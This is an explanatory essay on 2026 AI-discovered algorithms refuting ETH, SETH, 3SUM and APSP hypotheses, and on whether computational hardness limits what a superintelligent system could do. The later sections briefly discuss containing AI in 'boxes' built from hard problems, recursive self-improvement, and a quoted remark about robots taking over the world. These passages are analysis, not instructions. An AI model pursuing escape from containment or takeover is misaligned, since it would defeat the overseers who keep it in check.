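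In k-SAT, each condition can have up to k items. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, no algorithm can do much better than trying every assignment when the conditions are long enough. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists couldn't be completely confident in either SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but would "not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". Ten years later, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted SETH in the same month.

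On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in time

2^O(n × log log n / √log n),

apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the formula. It also counts the solutions. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c > 0, the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn).

Anthropic released its own refutation within a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to study its proof.

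Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm. Kintali's algorithm takes about 2^(εn) steps for any ε we choose in advance. That is enough to refute ETH, because we can choose an ε smaller than any proposed value of c.

In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an 18-page elementary proof. John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to explore them and write them up.

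### How the algorithm avoids trying everything

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea of one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. To count the solutions of a formula, we take each choice of values, score each condition 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and multiply the scores. The product is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products for all choices gives the number of solutions.

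Counting solutions gets much easier if the formula splits. Suppose 100 variables form two groups of 50, and no condition involves variables from both groups. We can then count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two numbers, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ choices instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their conditions connect all the variables.

The algorithm therefore changes the formula gradually until it does split. Take the formula

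(x or y) and (y or z),

whose two conditions share y. In the second condition only, we replace y by the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number we can vary. At T = 0 this is the original formula. To allow for values between 0 and 1, we give "a or b" the score a + b − ab, which is the usual score when a and b are 0 or 1. Now we add up the products:

- If z = 1, the second condition scores 1, whatever T is. Three of the four choices for x and y satisfy the first condition, so these choices contribute 3.
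- If z = 0, the second condition scores (1 − T)y. This is zero unless y = 1, and then x can be either true or false, so these choices contribute 2(1 − T).

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition becomes "z or z", so the formula splits into a condition on x and y, which has three solutions, and a condition on z, which has one. The total is therefore 3 × 1 = 3, which matches 5 − 2T. If we also know that the total falls by 2 for each unit increase in T, we can work back from 3 at T = 1 to 5 at T = 0, the number of solutions of the original formula.

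For larger formulas, the total is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and rates of change at several values of T where the formula splits, then uses them to work out the value at T = 0. Lipton's argument about the permanent similarly recovers a hard value from easier ones.

A heavily connected formula can't split completely at any single value of T, so the algorithm lets the groups share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and goes through every combination of summaries. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means computing more rates of change. Most of the proof shows how to keep the counting, the combinations of summaries and the rates of change all well below 2ⁿ steps at the same time. OpenAI gets its best bound by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers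 along a network.

### Input sizes at which it helps

We can get a rough idea of how slowly the new bound improves by setting its hidden constant to 1. The running time is then a base raised to the power n, where the base falls as n grows.

| Variables | Base |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1.63 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.42 |
| 10⁷⁸ | 1.31 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1.12 |

Even with this generous constant, the general bound improves on the older 1.308ⁿ only for formulas with more than about 10⁷⁸ variables (for comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms).

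The real constants are much worse. Szeider's note *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, published the day after the announcement, works out how large a formula must be before OpenAI's method does anything other than exhaustive search. For the version with the best bound, the formula needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, it needs about 2 to the power ten billion. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, both versions just try every choice of values.

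Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, made a similar calculation comparing Anthropic's algorithm with the best older ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, he lowered the crossover point from about 2^33858 conditions to 2^420. He also argues that better constants won't make the algorithm practical. By his estimate, no algorithm with the same basic design can gain anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

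Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning solvers engineers already use.

### Which other problems become easier

Computational Complexity points out that the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm takes about 2ⁿ steps. It also doesn't speed up *subset sum*, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target and takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, but the translations of these two use too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

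For the travelling salesman problem, a natural translation writes each city's position in the tour as a binary number. That takes about log₂ n variables per city, or about 10,000 variables for 1,000 cities. The new algorithm divides the exponent by less than √log n, which is too little to offset the translation's extra factor of about log n, so the running time is worse than the 2ⁿ we already had.

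Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people does become easier. The formula needs one variable per person, a condition for each pair who aren't friends, and extra variables, proportional in number to n, to count the group. It therefore has only a few times n variables, so the new running time applies to this problem too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, the problem of the contradictory measurements, among the problems that become easier in this way.

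Theorists had used ETH to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. As Fortnow notes, the failure of ETH removes the argument for those bounds but doesn't make them false. For example, it may still be true that finding k people who are all friends with each other in a group of n takes about n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

In the *cluster editing* problem, we add or remove at most k links to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. ETH implied that this takes exponential time in k. ETH's failure reopened the question, but the new 3-SAT algorithm didn't answer it directly because the existing translations of cluster editing into 3-SAT produced formulas that were too large. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) found a new translation, which showed that the exponential bound was false too.

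### 3SUM and shortest paths

The *3SUM* problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A good method is to sort the numbers and then, for each number a, look for two others that add up to −a. In the list −8, −3, 1, 2, 7, for example, a = −8 needs two numbers that add up to 8. We start with the outermost of the rest, −3 and 7. They add up to only 4, so we move the left end inwards to 1, and 1 + 7 = 8. Each a takes at most about n moves, so the whole search takes about n² steps.

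*All-pairs shortest paths* (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The classical algorithm goes through the points one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether passing through that point makes the route shorter. For n points, this takes n rounds of n² checks, or n³ steps.

The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that no algorithm improves on these exponents, 2 and 3, by any fixed amount. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP with whole-number lengths of moderate size.

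Both problems translate into one about counting common friends. There are two large groups of N people each and a small group of D people. Given a list of pairs, each with one person from each large group, we want to know how many friends in the small group each pair has in common. We could check all D people for each pair, which takes about N² × √D steps if the list has N²/√D pairs. Or we could use matrix multiplication to compute the answers for all N² possible pairs, but writing down those answers alone takes at least N² steps.

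Claude's algorithm starts like a matrix multiplication but skips the steps that affect only pairs not on the list. If D is at most N^(1/18), it takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per possible pair. It adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 matrix multiplication method, which is based on a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

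Many theorists had considered a version of this friends problem one of the most reliably hard in the field, because 3SUM and APSP both reduce to it. But a reduction from 3SUM to another problem also provides a way to solve 3SUM faster if the other problem turns out to be easy. The reductions that had been evidence of hardness yielded faster algorithms for a long list of problems.

Researchers had also proved that 3SUM needs n² steps, but only for algorithms that work by testing the signs of weighted sums of three of the numbers, and the new algorithm doesn't work that way.

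We can work out what the 3SUM result is worth for a billion numbers. Dividing n² by n^1.9992 gives

n^0.0008 = (10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017.

The new algorithm therefore takes about 1.6% fewer steps, if its constant factors are no worse. At a billion steps per second, the old method takes about 32 years and the new one would save about six months. The new algorithm would halve the number of steps only if the input had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

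For APSP with a million points, the new algorithm saves about 0.7%. A 2018 algorithm by Williams saves much more at practical sizes, at least in theory. It divides n³ by 2^Ω(√log n), which for a million points is about 22 if the hidden constant is 1. The new algorithm refuted the hypothesis because its advantage grows as a fixed power of n, and any such power is enough, however small.

Chan, Itakura and colleagues soon found a different algorithm for 3SUM that also beats n² by a fixed power (*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, 2026). Their approach also refutes the corresponding hypotheses for sums of five, seven and every larger odd number of terms.

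### The record so far

The table lists the main hardness conjectures covered here, with the opinions Gasarch, Fortnow, Aaronson and others expressed about them. It includes the matrix multiplication exponent, although the popular guess there was that a faster algorithm existed.

| Conjecture | Opinion beforehand | Outcome | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps (ETH) | widely believed | false | none at any size a computer can store |
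| k-SAT needs nearly 2ⁿ steps for large k (SETH) | uncertain, but unlikely to fall soon | false | the same |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | widely believed | false: n^1.9992 | under 2% at a billion numbers, before constants |
| APSP needs about n³ steps | widely believed | false: n^2.9995 | under 1% at a million points, before constants |
| Low-degree polynomials mark the limit for noisy problems | a standard guide | false | artificial examples only |
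| Matrix multiplication has exponent 2 | "extreme confidence" among many | false: exactly 9/4 | none so far |
| Unique Games Conjecture | many doubters | true | rules out better worst-case guarantees for many approximation problems |
| VP ≠ VNP | true, but very hard to prove | true | none so far |
| P ≠ NP | most believe it | open | |

Gasarch counts himself "1-for-4" because ETH, 3SUM and APSP failed and Unique Games held. Some of these results aren't independent, since the same algorithm refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, and SETH had to fail once ETH did.

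Most of the conjectures that failed specified a precise running time, such as n² rather than n^1.9992. The two that held were coarser, stating that a task is NP-hard or needs more than polynomially many steps. A precise conjecture is easier to refute because even a slightly faster algorithm refutes it. So we shouldn't treat the failure of ETH as a measure of how likely P ≠ NP is to fail.

### Weak evidence or nearly right?

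One response to these results is that decades of failure were weak evidence of hardness. The ingredients of the 3SUM algorithm had been in print since the early 1980s, and two leading experts had tried something close to it. Mazor and Pass's refutation of ETH is elementary and takes 18 pages. In both cases, researchers could have found the algorithm with existing techniques but didn't.

The other response is that the conjectures were nearly right. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It says that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because their exponent, n × log log n / √log n, grows more slowly than n but eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every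 ε > 0.

Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds that depended on ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, ETH implies that finding the shortest tour of n points in the plane takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some c > 0. Under SH, the bound is 2^(n^a) for any a below one half. For 10,000 points, ignoring constants, taking a = 0.49 lowers the bound from 2¹⁰⁰ to about 2⁹¹.

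Some lower bounds that followed from ETH don't follow from SH. Suppose we arrange people in k rows of k and want to pick one person from each row so that everyone picked is friends with each other. Trying every combination takes k^k steps, and ETH implied that we can't do much better. SH doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps, which for k = 20 is about a million instead of 10²⁶. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* reports that the new 3-SAT algorithms aren't known to help in general, and that Szeider proposes keeping the old bound as a separate conjecture.

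"Nearly right" fairly describes the algorithms we have now, but a small first improvement is weak evidence of where the improvements will stop. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent of the logarithm in the Fourier transform bound by a tiny fraction, and in November the exponent's true value turned out to be one half. It would be rash to assume that 3SUM will stay at n^1.9992 just because the first improved algorithm has that running time.

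When assessing a claim about a superintelligent system, it is useful to ask how far wrong the conjecture could be before the claim fails. Suppose the claim is that nobody can solve the worst 3-SAT formulas with 1,000 variables. Ignoring constants, if the true running time were 2^(n^0.9), such a formula would still take about 2⁵⁰¹ steps, and the claim would survive. If it were 2^√n, the formula would take about 3 billion steps, or three seconds at a billion steps per second, and the claim would fail. Decades of failure to find such a fast algorithm make the second case seem unlikely, but either case would refute ETH, which those decades also made seem unlikely.

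### Replacement conjectures

Gasarch suggests new conjectures with more room for error:

- 3SUM needs at least about n^1.5 steps.
- APSP needs at least about n^2.5 steps.
- There is some c between 0 and 1 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

He adds that the first may last only until an AI system finds an algorithm with exponent 1.499999.

These conjectures are safer because they rule out less. The first is consistent with an algorithm that takes n^1.5 steps, which would solve 3SUM for a billion numbers in about nine hours instead of 32 years. The third would still hold if c were as small as 0.1, and then a formula with a million variables might take only about 2⁴ steps, apart from the constant and polynomial factors that the notation hides. The third conjecture rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but by itself it gives no reason to think that any formula of practical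 size is hard.

Brunner and colleagues also list fallback positions in case SH fails. They measure a problem's difficulty by its *power index*, the smallest α for which algorithms can solve it in about 2^(L^α) steps. SH is the conjecture that satisfiability has power index 1. If someone finds an algorithm that takes about 2^(L^0.8) steps, theorists could still conjecture that the index is above zero. If that also fails, they could turn to finer measures near polynomial time.

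By this measure, the refutation of ETH brought us no closer to P = NP. The best known upper bound on the index was 1 before October 2026 and is still 1. An index of 0 is necessary for P = NP, but not sufficient. Fortnow makes a similar point. Solving everything in NP in less than exponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n itself shrinks to zero, and the new algorithms are not close to that fast.

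### Whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near

Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and nothing in 2026 gave them a strong reason to change their minds. They disagree about how soon someone will prove it.

On November 25, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". The day before, OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is above 2. He had never expected that result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, so if he judged their relative difficulty correctly, a proof of P ≠ NP may be within reach too. He also expects more surprising algorithms, including some that break ciphers now in use.

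A week later, Fortnow's advice to readers of Computational Complexity who expect AI to settle the question soon was "don't hold your breath". He believes a proof needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. The recent results are consistent with this view, because the bounds for matrix multiplication and the permanent apply only to arithmetic circuits, not ordinary programs.

Aaronson's and Fortnow's past expectations are not much of a guide. Aaronson was surprised by how easily the matrix multiplication bound fell. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before an AI system could take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proofs. In November 2026 he admitted that he had not imagined AI would be finding the proofs itself within five years. He wrote that he had given up predicting what it would prove next, except on P versus NP.

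## Drawing a forecast about a superintelligent system

Complexity results concern how long algorithms take. Using them to forecast what a superintelligent system could do in the world, and usually how far it would surpass people, requires several more assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### The argument from hardness to limits

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern collects several versions of the argument before arguing against it. The most detailed is by the writer Ramez Naam, who starts from computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the molecule's size. Naam thinks designing a more advanced mind is probably a problem of this kind, so an AI that improved itself would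 soon run into diminishing returns.

Adams's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), the Pebblebed essay about boxes that no intelligence can escape, argues more generally that complexity theory classifies a problem by every possible way of solving it, so the solver's cleverness doesn't change the classification. Adams suggests building obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do for eavesdroppers. Even if nobody does, he expects AI systems to run into plenty of hard problems that arise naturally, as people do.

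We can write the argument as four steps:

1. The tasks that would let a system far exceed people contain hard problems.
2. A hard problem is hard for every reasoner, however intelligent.
3. More intelligence or computing therefore lets a system solve only slightly larger instances.
4. So the system will not far exceed people.

Gwern's own reconstruction has eight steps, because the conclusion needs further assumptions. Solving slightly larger instances must bring only slightly larger rewards, the rewards must not build up over time, and many such systems together must still achieve little.

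The claim that hard problems are hard for everyone is the most secure of the four. It is true wherever someone has proved a lower bound that covers every algorithm, and for NP-complete problems in the worst case if P ≠ NP. Adams concedes that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, but regards this as a tiny gap. We can grant P ≠ NP when judging the argument, since the other steps have problems even if it is true.

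The claim also undermines some of the arguments that rely on it. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying that people who can make progress on problems too hard for computers "need never fear for lack of work". But a problem that is hard for every reasoner is hard for those people too. Myhrvold's examples of impressive AI are chess and Go. The general versions of both games are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, yet human players have lost to machines at both.

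### Whether the task contains the hard problem

Adams gives three examples of NP-complete problems: finding the shortest round trip, satisfying a logical formula, and the *knapsack problem* of choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Everyday tasks often resemble NP-complete problems. Packing a suitcase is like the knapsack problem, and fitting exams into time slots is like map coloring. These resemblances don't show that no AI could do such tasks perfectly.

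Suppose we have 50 things to pack and an airline limit of 23 kilos. There are 2⁵⁰ selections, but if we weigh everything to the nearest 100 grams, there are only 230 different weights up to the limit. As in the coin problem, we can go through the items one at a time and record the best value we can reach at each weight. That takes about 11,500 table entries, which a laptop can fill in well under a second, and the result is the best possible selection. The knapsack problem is NP-complete only because its weights can have any number of digits, and the weights here have at most three.

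As with scheduling and 3-SAT, the mistake is to translate packing into the knapsack problem instead of the reverse. To show that packing is hard, we would have to turn every knapsack problem, including those with weights with very many digits, into a suitcase somebody might want to pack. People who argue from hardness to limits on AI seldom check whether this can be done.

A system may also be able to change the task. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker. Its owners can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. A self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. The machine then no longer has to solve the original vision problem, which is still as hard as before.

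*10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that one incomputable step doesn't make a whole plan incomputable, because the planner may find a way around it. A commenter suggested that intelligence must eventually come down to trying out possibilities, so the number of combinations would limit it. The author replied that people design engines and computer processors, although trying out designs at random would never produce one. Someone who didn't know that processors existed might guess that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error.

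The processor example shows that this kind of guess can be badly wrong. The example is weaker evidence about design problems in general, because engineers tend to choose problems they can make progress on.

Complexity class is still a useful guide. With no other information, we would correctly expect sorting a list to be far easier than exactly simulating a large quantum system. A team that planned to build an AI around exact reasoning in large networks of probabilities could learn from NP-hardness that the plan won't scale, whatever hardware they buy. Approximation doesn't always avoid the difficulty either, as Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT shows.

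A problem's complexity class is good evidence when we know little else, especially when we are choosing a general method, but it loses most of its value once we have measurements on the inputs that matter. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances have already brought us to Fortnow's "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of P = NP even though the conjecture is still open.

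### What a thousand times more computing buys

We can check with arithmetic whether more computing buys only slightly larger instances. Suppose an algorithm takes f(n) steps on inputs of size n, and we can now afford c times as many steps as before. The new largest size m satisfies f(m) = c × f(n). This gives:

- m = c^(1/k) × n if the algorithm takes nᵏ steps
- m = n + b × log₂ c if it takes 2^(n/b) steps.

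For a thousandfold increase, log₂ c is about 10. The table starts from a budget of 10¹⁵ steps, or about 12 days at a billion steps per second, and ignores constant factors.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁵ steps | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | ten times as large |
| 2^√n | about 2,500 | about 3,600 | about 1,100 more |
| 2^(n/10) | about 500 | about 600 | 100 more |
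| 1.308ⁿ | about 128 | about 154 | 26 more |
| 2ⁿ | about 50 | about 60 | 10 more |

More computing therefore allows only slightly larger problems to be solved if the time is 2ⁿ, but much larger ones if it is n³. The word "hard" doesn't distinguish between the last four rows, since all grow faster than any polynomial. If each variable is a delivery, planning 100 more might add another van's daily round, while planning 10 more might not justify the cost of the electricity.

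Constant factors work the same way, because code that runs a thousand times as fast has the same effect as a thousand times the hardware. Gwern argues that better code and specialised chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful system could also acquire more computers. If this lets it handle inputs two or ten times as large, the difference would not be slight. That argument holds for n³, where ten times the size takes a thousand times the computing, but it fails for 2ⁿ. Going from 50 variables to 100 then takes about 10¹⁵ times the computing, which is more than better code will provide.

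Better algorithms can solve problems that extra hardware can't. With 10¹⁵ steps, trying every choice of values solves 3-SAT formulas with about 50 variables, while the algorithm that takes 1.308ⁿ steps for n variables handles about 128. Trying every choice for 128 variables would take about 3 × 10²³ times as much computing. A system much better than people at mathematics might therefore gain more from the algorithms it found than from even a very large number of extra processors.

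The argument also needs a comparison with people, but the table only compares a computer with a faster computer. A person who checks one candidate per second, without sleeping, gets through about 2²⁵ candidates in a year. A computer that checks a billion per second gets through about 2⁵⁵. So even if the time is 2ⁿ and both simply try every choice, the computer can handle more than twice as many variables as the person, although neither will ever reach 100 this way.

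Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about robots taking over the world. The robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with rules of thumb that are imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave us, and wouldn't have to solve every problem in NP.

### A system that designs its successor

Naam also applies the argument to self-improvement. If designing intelligence is an "N²" problem, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2. This can't be right as it stands, because the team, with intelligence 1, built an AI of intelligence 2, while that smarter AI could only build one of intelligence 1.41. Gwern adds that the AI could always do better than 70% by copying itself.

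Naam's second post uses a consistent model. A designer of intelligence 1 can create an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty grows with the square of the level one is aiming for. A designer of intelligence I can then create

2 × √I.

Starting from 1, intelligence rises over successive generations to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and eventually levels off at 4. If the difficulty grows with the cube of intelligence instead, the limit is 2.83. Naam concludes that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway.

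That conclusion is much weaker than the one the argument was supposed to reach. In this model, the system still ends up four times as intelligent as the entire team that started the process. As Gwern points out, improvement would matter even if it eventually stopped, because it would stop somewhere above the human level.

The model also holds computing fixed, and Naam acknowledges that it leaves out general improvements in hardware. Suppose each generation has twice as much computing as the one before, and the effort it can put into design is its intelligence times its computing. The same formula, with effort in place of I, then gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, without levelling off. Naam could fairly answer that computing can't double forever. But then the limit comes from energy, factories and money, and we would need to know about those to estimate it.

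A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined a unit of intelligence. In complexity theory, n is the length of an input, which anyone can count. Without a comparable measure of intelligence, there is no way to find out whether designing a mind takes N² steps or any other number. Adams complains that predictions of superintelligence rest on a word without a technical definition, and his complaint applies equally to calculations meant to show that such a system will level off.

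Animals offer a rough example of how diminishing returns can still have enormous effects. By Gwern's figures, a house mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever, so each extra neuron probably adds less than the last. Yet the step from cat-sized to human-sized brains changed the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure, since elephants have about three times as many as we do.

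### How small advantages add up

Even if a system solved only slightly larger problems than people can, the results might not be slight. In competition, the reward often depends on who does better rather than on how much better they do. Gwern works through an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 had a rating of about 3358. The usual rating formula gives the program an expected score of

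1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it wins 99.8% of five-game matches.

Much smaller advantages also add up over a long enough contest. A player who wins 55% of games wins a five-game match only 59% of the time. The chance of winning the match rises to 84% over 101 games and 99.9% over 1,001 games.

In business, too, a small improvement can have a large effect. Suppose a shipping company takes in 100 million dollars and spends 97 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1 million, profit rises by a third, from 3 million to 4 million. For this reason, Gwern argues that a company that removed the last one or two percent of waste from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals.

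Gwern's own figures illustrate a limit to this reply. By 2007, the best known tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A superintelligent route planner with the same map could shorten it by at most that much. Any larger reduction would have to come from somewhere else, such as better forecasts of demand. Similarly, a superintelligent system could do no better than draw against a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because the adult already plays perfectly.

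A hard problem can leave a superintelligent system more room to exceed people than an easy one does. That room depends on how far people are from the best possible result, and hardness is a poor guide to that distance. The system can only be faster at a problem everyone already solves exactly, but where nobody can find the exact solution, it may do much better than people while staying far from perfect, as programs do in chess.

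Gwern's last objection is that programs can be copied. Producing a world champion at Go takes more than 15 years of training and selection from millions of children, but a program that plays as well can simply be copied. How much the copies achieve depends on the task. A thousand copies working on separate engineering projects may get a thousand times as much done, but a thousand copies sharing a single search that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about 10 more variables than one copy can.

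### What different kinds of evidence support

A forecast about a superintelligent system can rest on several kinds of evidence, and they support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| an algorithm for the task | a system with enough time, memory and data can do it | that the algorithm is fast enough to use |
| a proven lower bound | no system limited to the operations in the proof can do better on all large inputs | a limit for other operations, small inputs or typical inputs |
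| a person or machine that already does the task | the task is feasible for inputs of that size and kind | that it stays feasible as the inputs grow |
| no known fast algorithm | nobody has found one yet | that none exists, or that a superintelligent system would find one |

Abilities are easier to prove than limits, because one algorithm is enough to prove an ability, while a limit requires an argument about every algorithm. Quanta Magazine calls such statements "notoriously hard" to prove. So for most practical tasks that seem hard, we have a record of failed attempts but neither a fast algorithm nor a strong lower bound.

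Decades of failure to find a faster algorithm can support a probability that a superintelligent system will find one. That probability should depend on how many people tried, how varied their methods were, and how much faster than the known algorithms a new one would have to be. It is a mistake to treat the failures as a lower bound, or to conclude that a superintelligence will succeed because nobody has proved the task impossible.

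That probability should also allow for the system being a better researcher than the people who failed. *From P =? NP to Practice* (2025) suggests that even if polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems exist, their descriptions may be too complex for unaided people to discover. In that case, human failure would be evidence mainly about algorithms simple enough for people to think of. The algorithms that refuted hardness conjectures in autumn 2026 don't quite fit this case, since people could follow them and soon simplified several. They show that an AI system can find algorithms experts have overlooked, but not ones experts could never have understood.

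A useful forecast therefore has to specify the task, the size and source of the inputs, the accuracy required and the time allowed. "No system will play n-by-n chess perfectly in polynomial time" meets this standard because a theorem proves it. The forecast "No system will run a factory much better than people do, because scheduling is NP-hard" is inadequate because it omits how large the schedules are, how close the present ones are to the optimum, and how much the factory's performance depends on scheduling.

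Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AI systems are omnipotent. To put a real limit on an AI, one would have to work out how computing and data turn into performance on many tasks, and how that performance turns into economic or military results. Adams could accept much of this and still fairly demand that forecasters not assume a superintelligence has unlimited powers of calculation. Some predictions do assume this from the outset, and complexity theory shows that it is a mistake.

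### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove a limit on AI without first picking a hard problem that an AI might have to solve. They argue that building a human-like system by learning from data is itself intractable, and conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys".

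Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has as many error-free examples of human behavior as she can collect, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she can take it for granted that a suitable program exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that for a randomly chosen situation s,

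probability that A's behavior in s is human-like ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviors, |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If there are 1,000 possible behaviors and 10 of them are human-like, a program that picks at random is right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin ε(n), and she doesn't have to succeed every time. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

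van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable with a reduction from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. We receive random examples, each a string x with a label y that is 0 or 1. Someone promises us that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The question is which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could solve it as follows:

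1. Give the method the examples, with x as the "situation" and y as the "behavior".
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

The learning method must find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't find one otherwise. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which most theorists believe is impossible.

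Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof's flaw is its use of arbitrary examples. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about people, but the proof assumes that it also works on data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The theorem therefore covers a much larger task, learning any behavior that some short, fast program could produce. Every fast learning method fails on data from some source, but the proof doesn't show that human beings are such a source.

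Applying the proof to other tasks shows that something is wrong with it. Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large set of photographs used to test image recognition. The steps of the proof stay the same, so it would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable too. But neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. The same proof would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

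This repeats the suitcase mistake. The proof reduces Perfect-vs-Chance to learning in general, but the conclusion requires a reduction to learning from people. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether each of its conditions has only two items, which would make it easy.

One possible defense is that human behavior may include the hard cases after all, because people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including ones that cryptographers designed so that nobody could learn them from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people who follow a long procedure write down intermediate steps, and learning may become much easier if the data include those steps. Without them, the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can predict the messages a person produces by encrypting with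 a secret random key, but failing to do so wouldn't make an AI any less human-like.

A repaired proof would also have to account for the *inductive bias* of learning methods, their tendency to pick up some kinds of pattern more readily than others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. A proof that learning from people is intractable would have to show that no design suits human behavior. It would also have to start from a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has.

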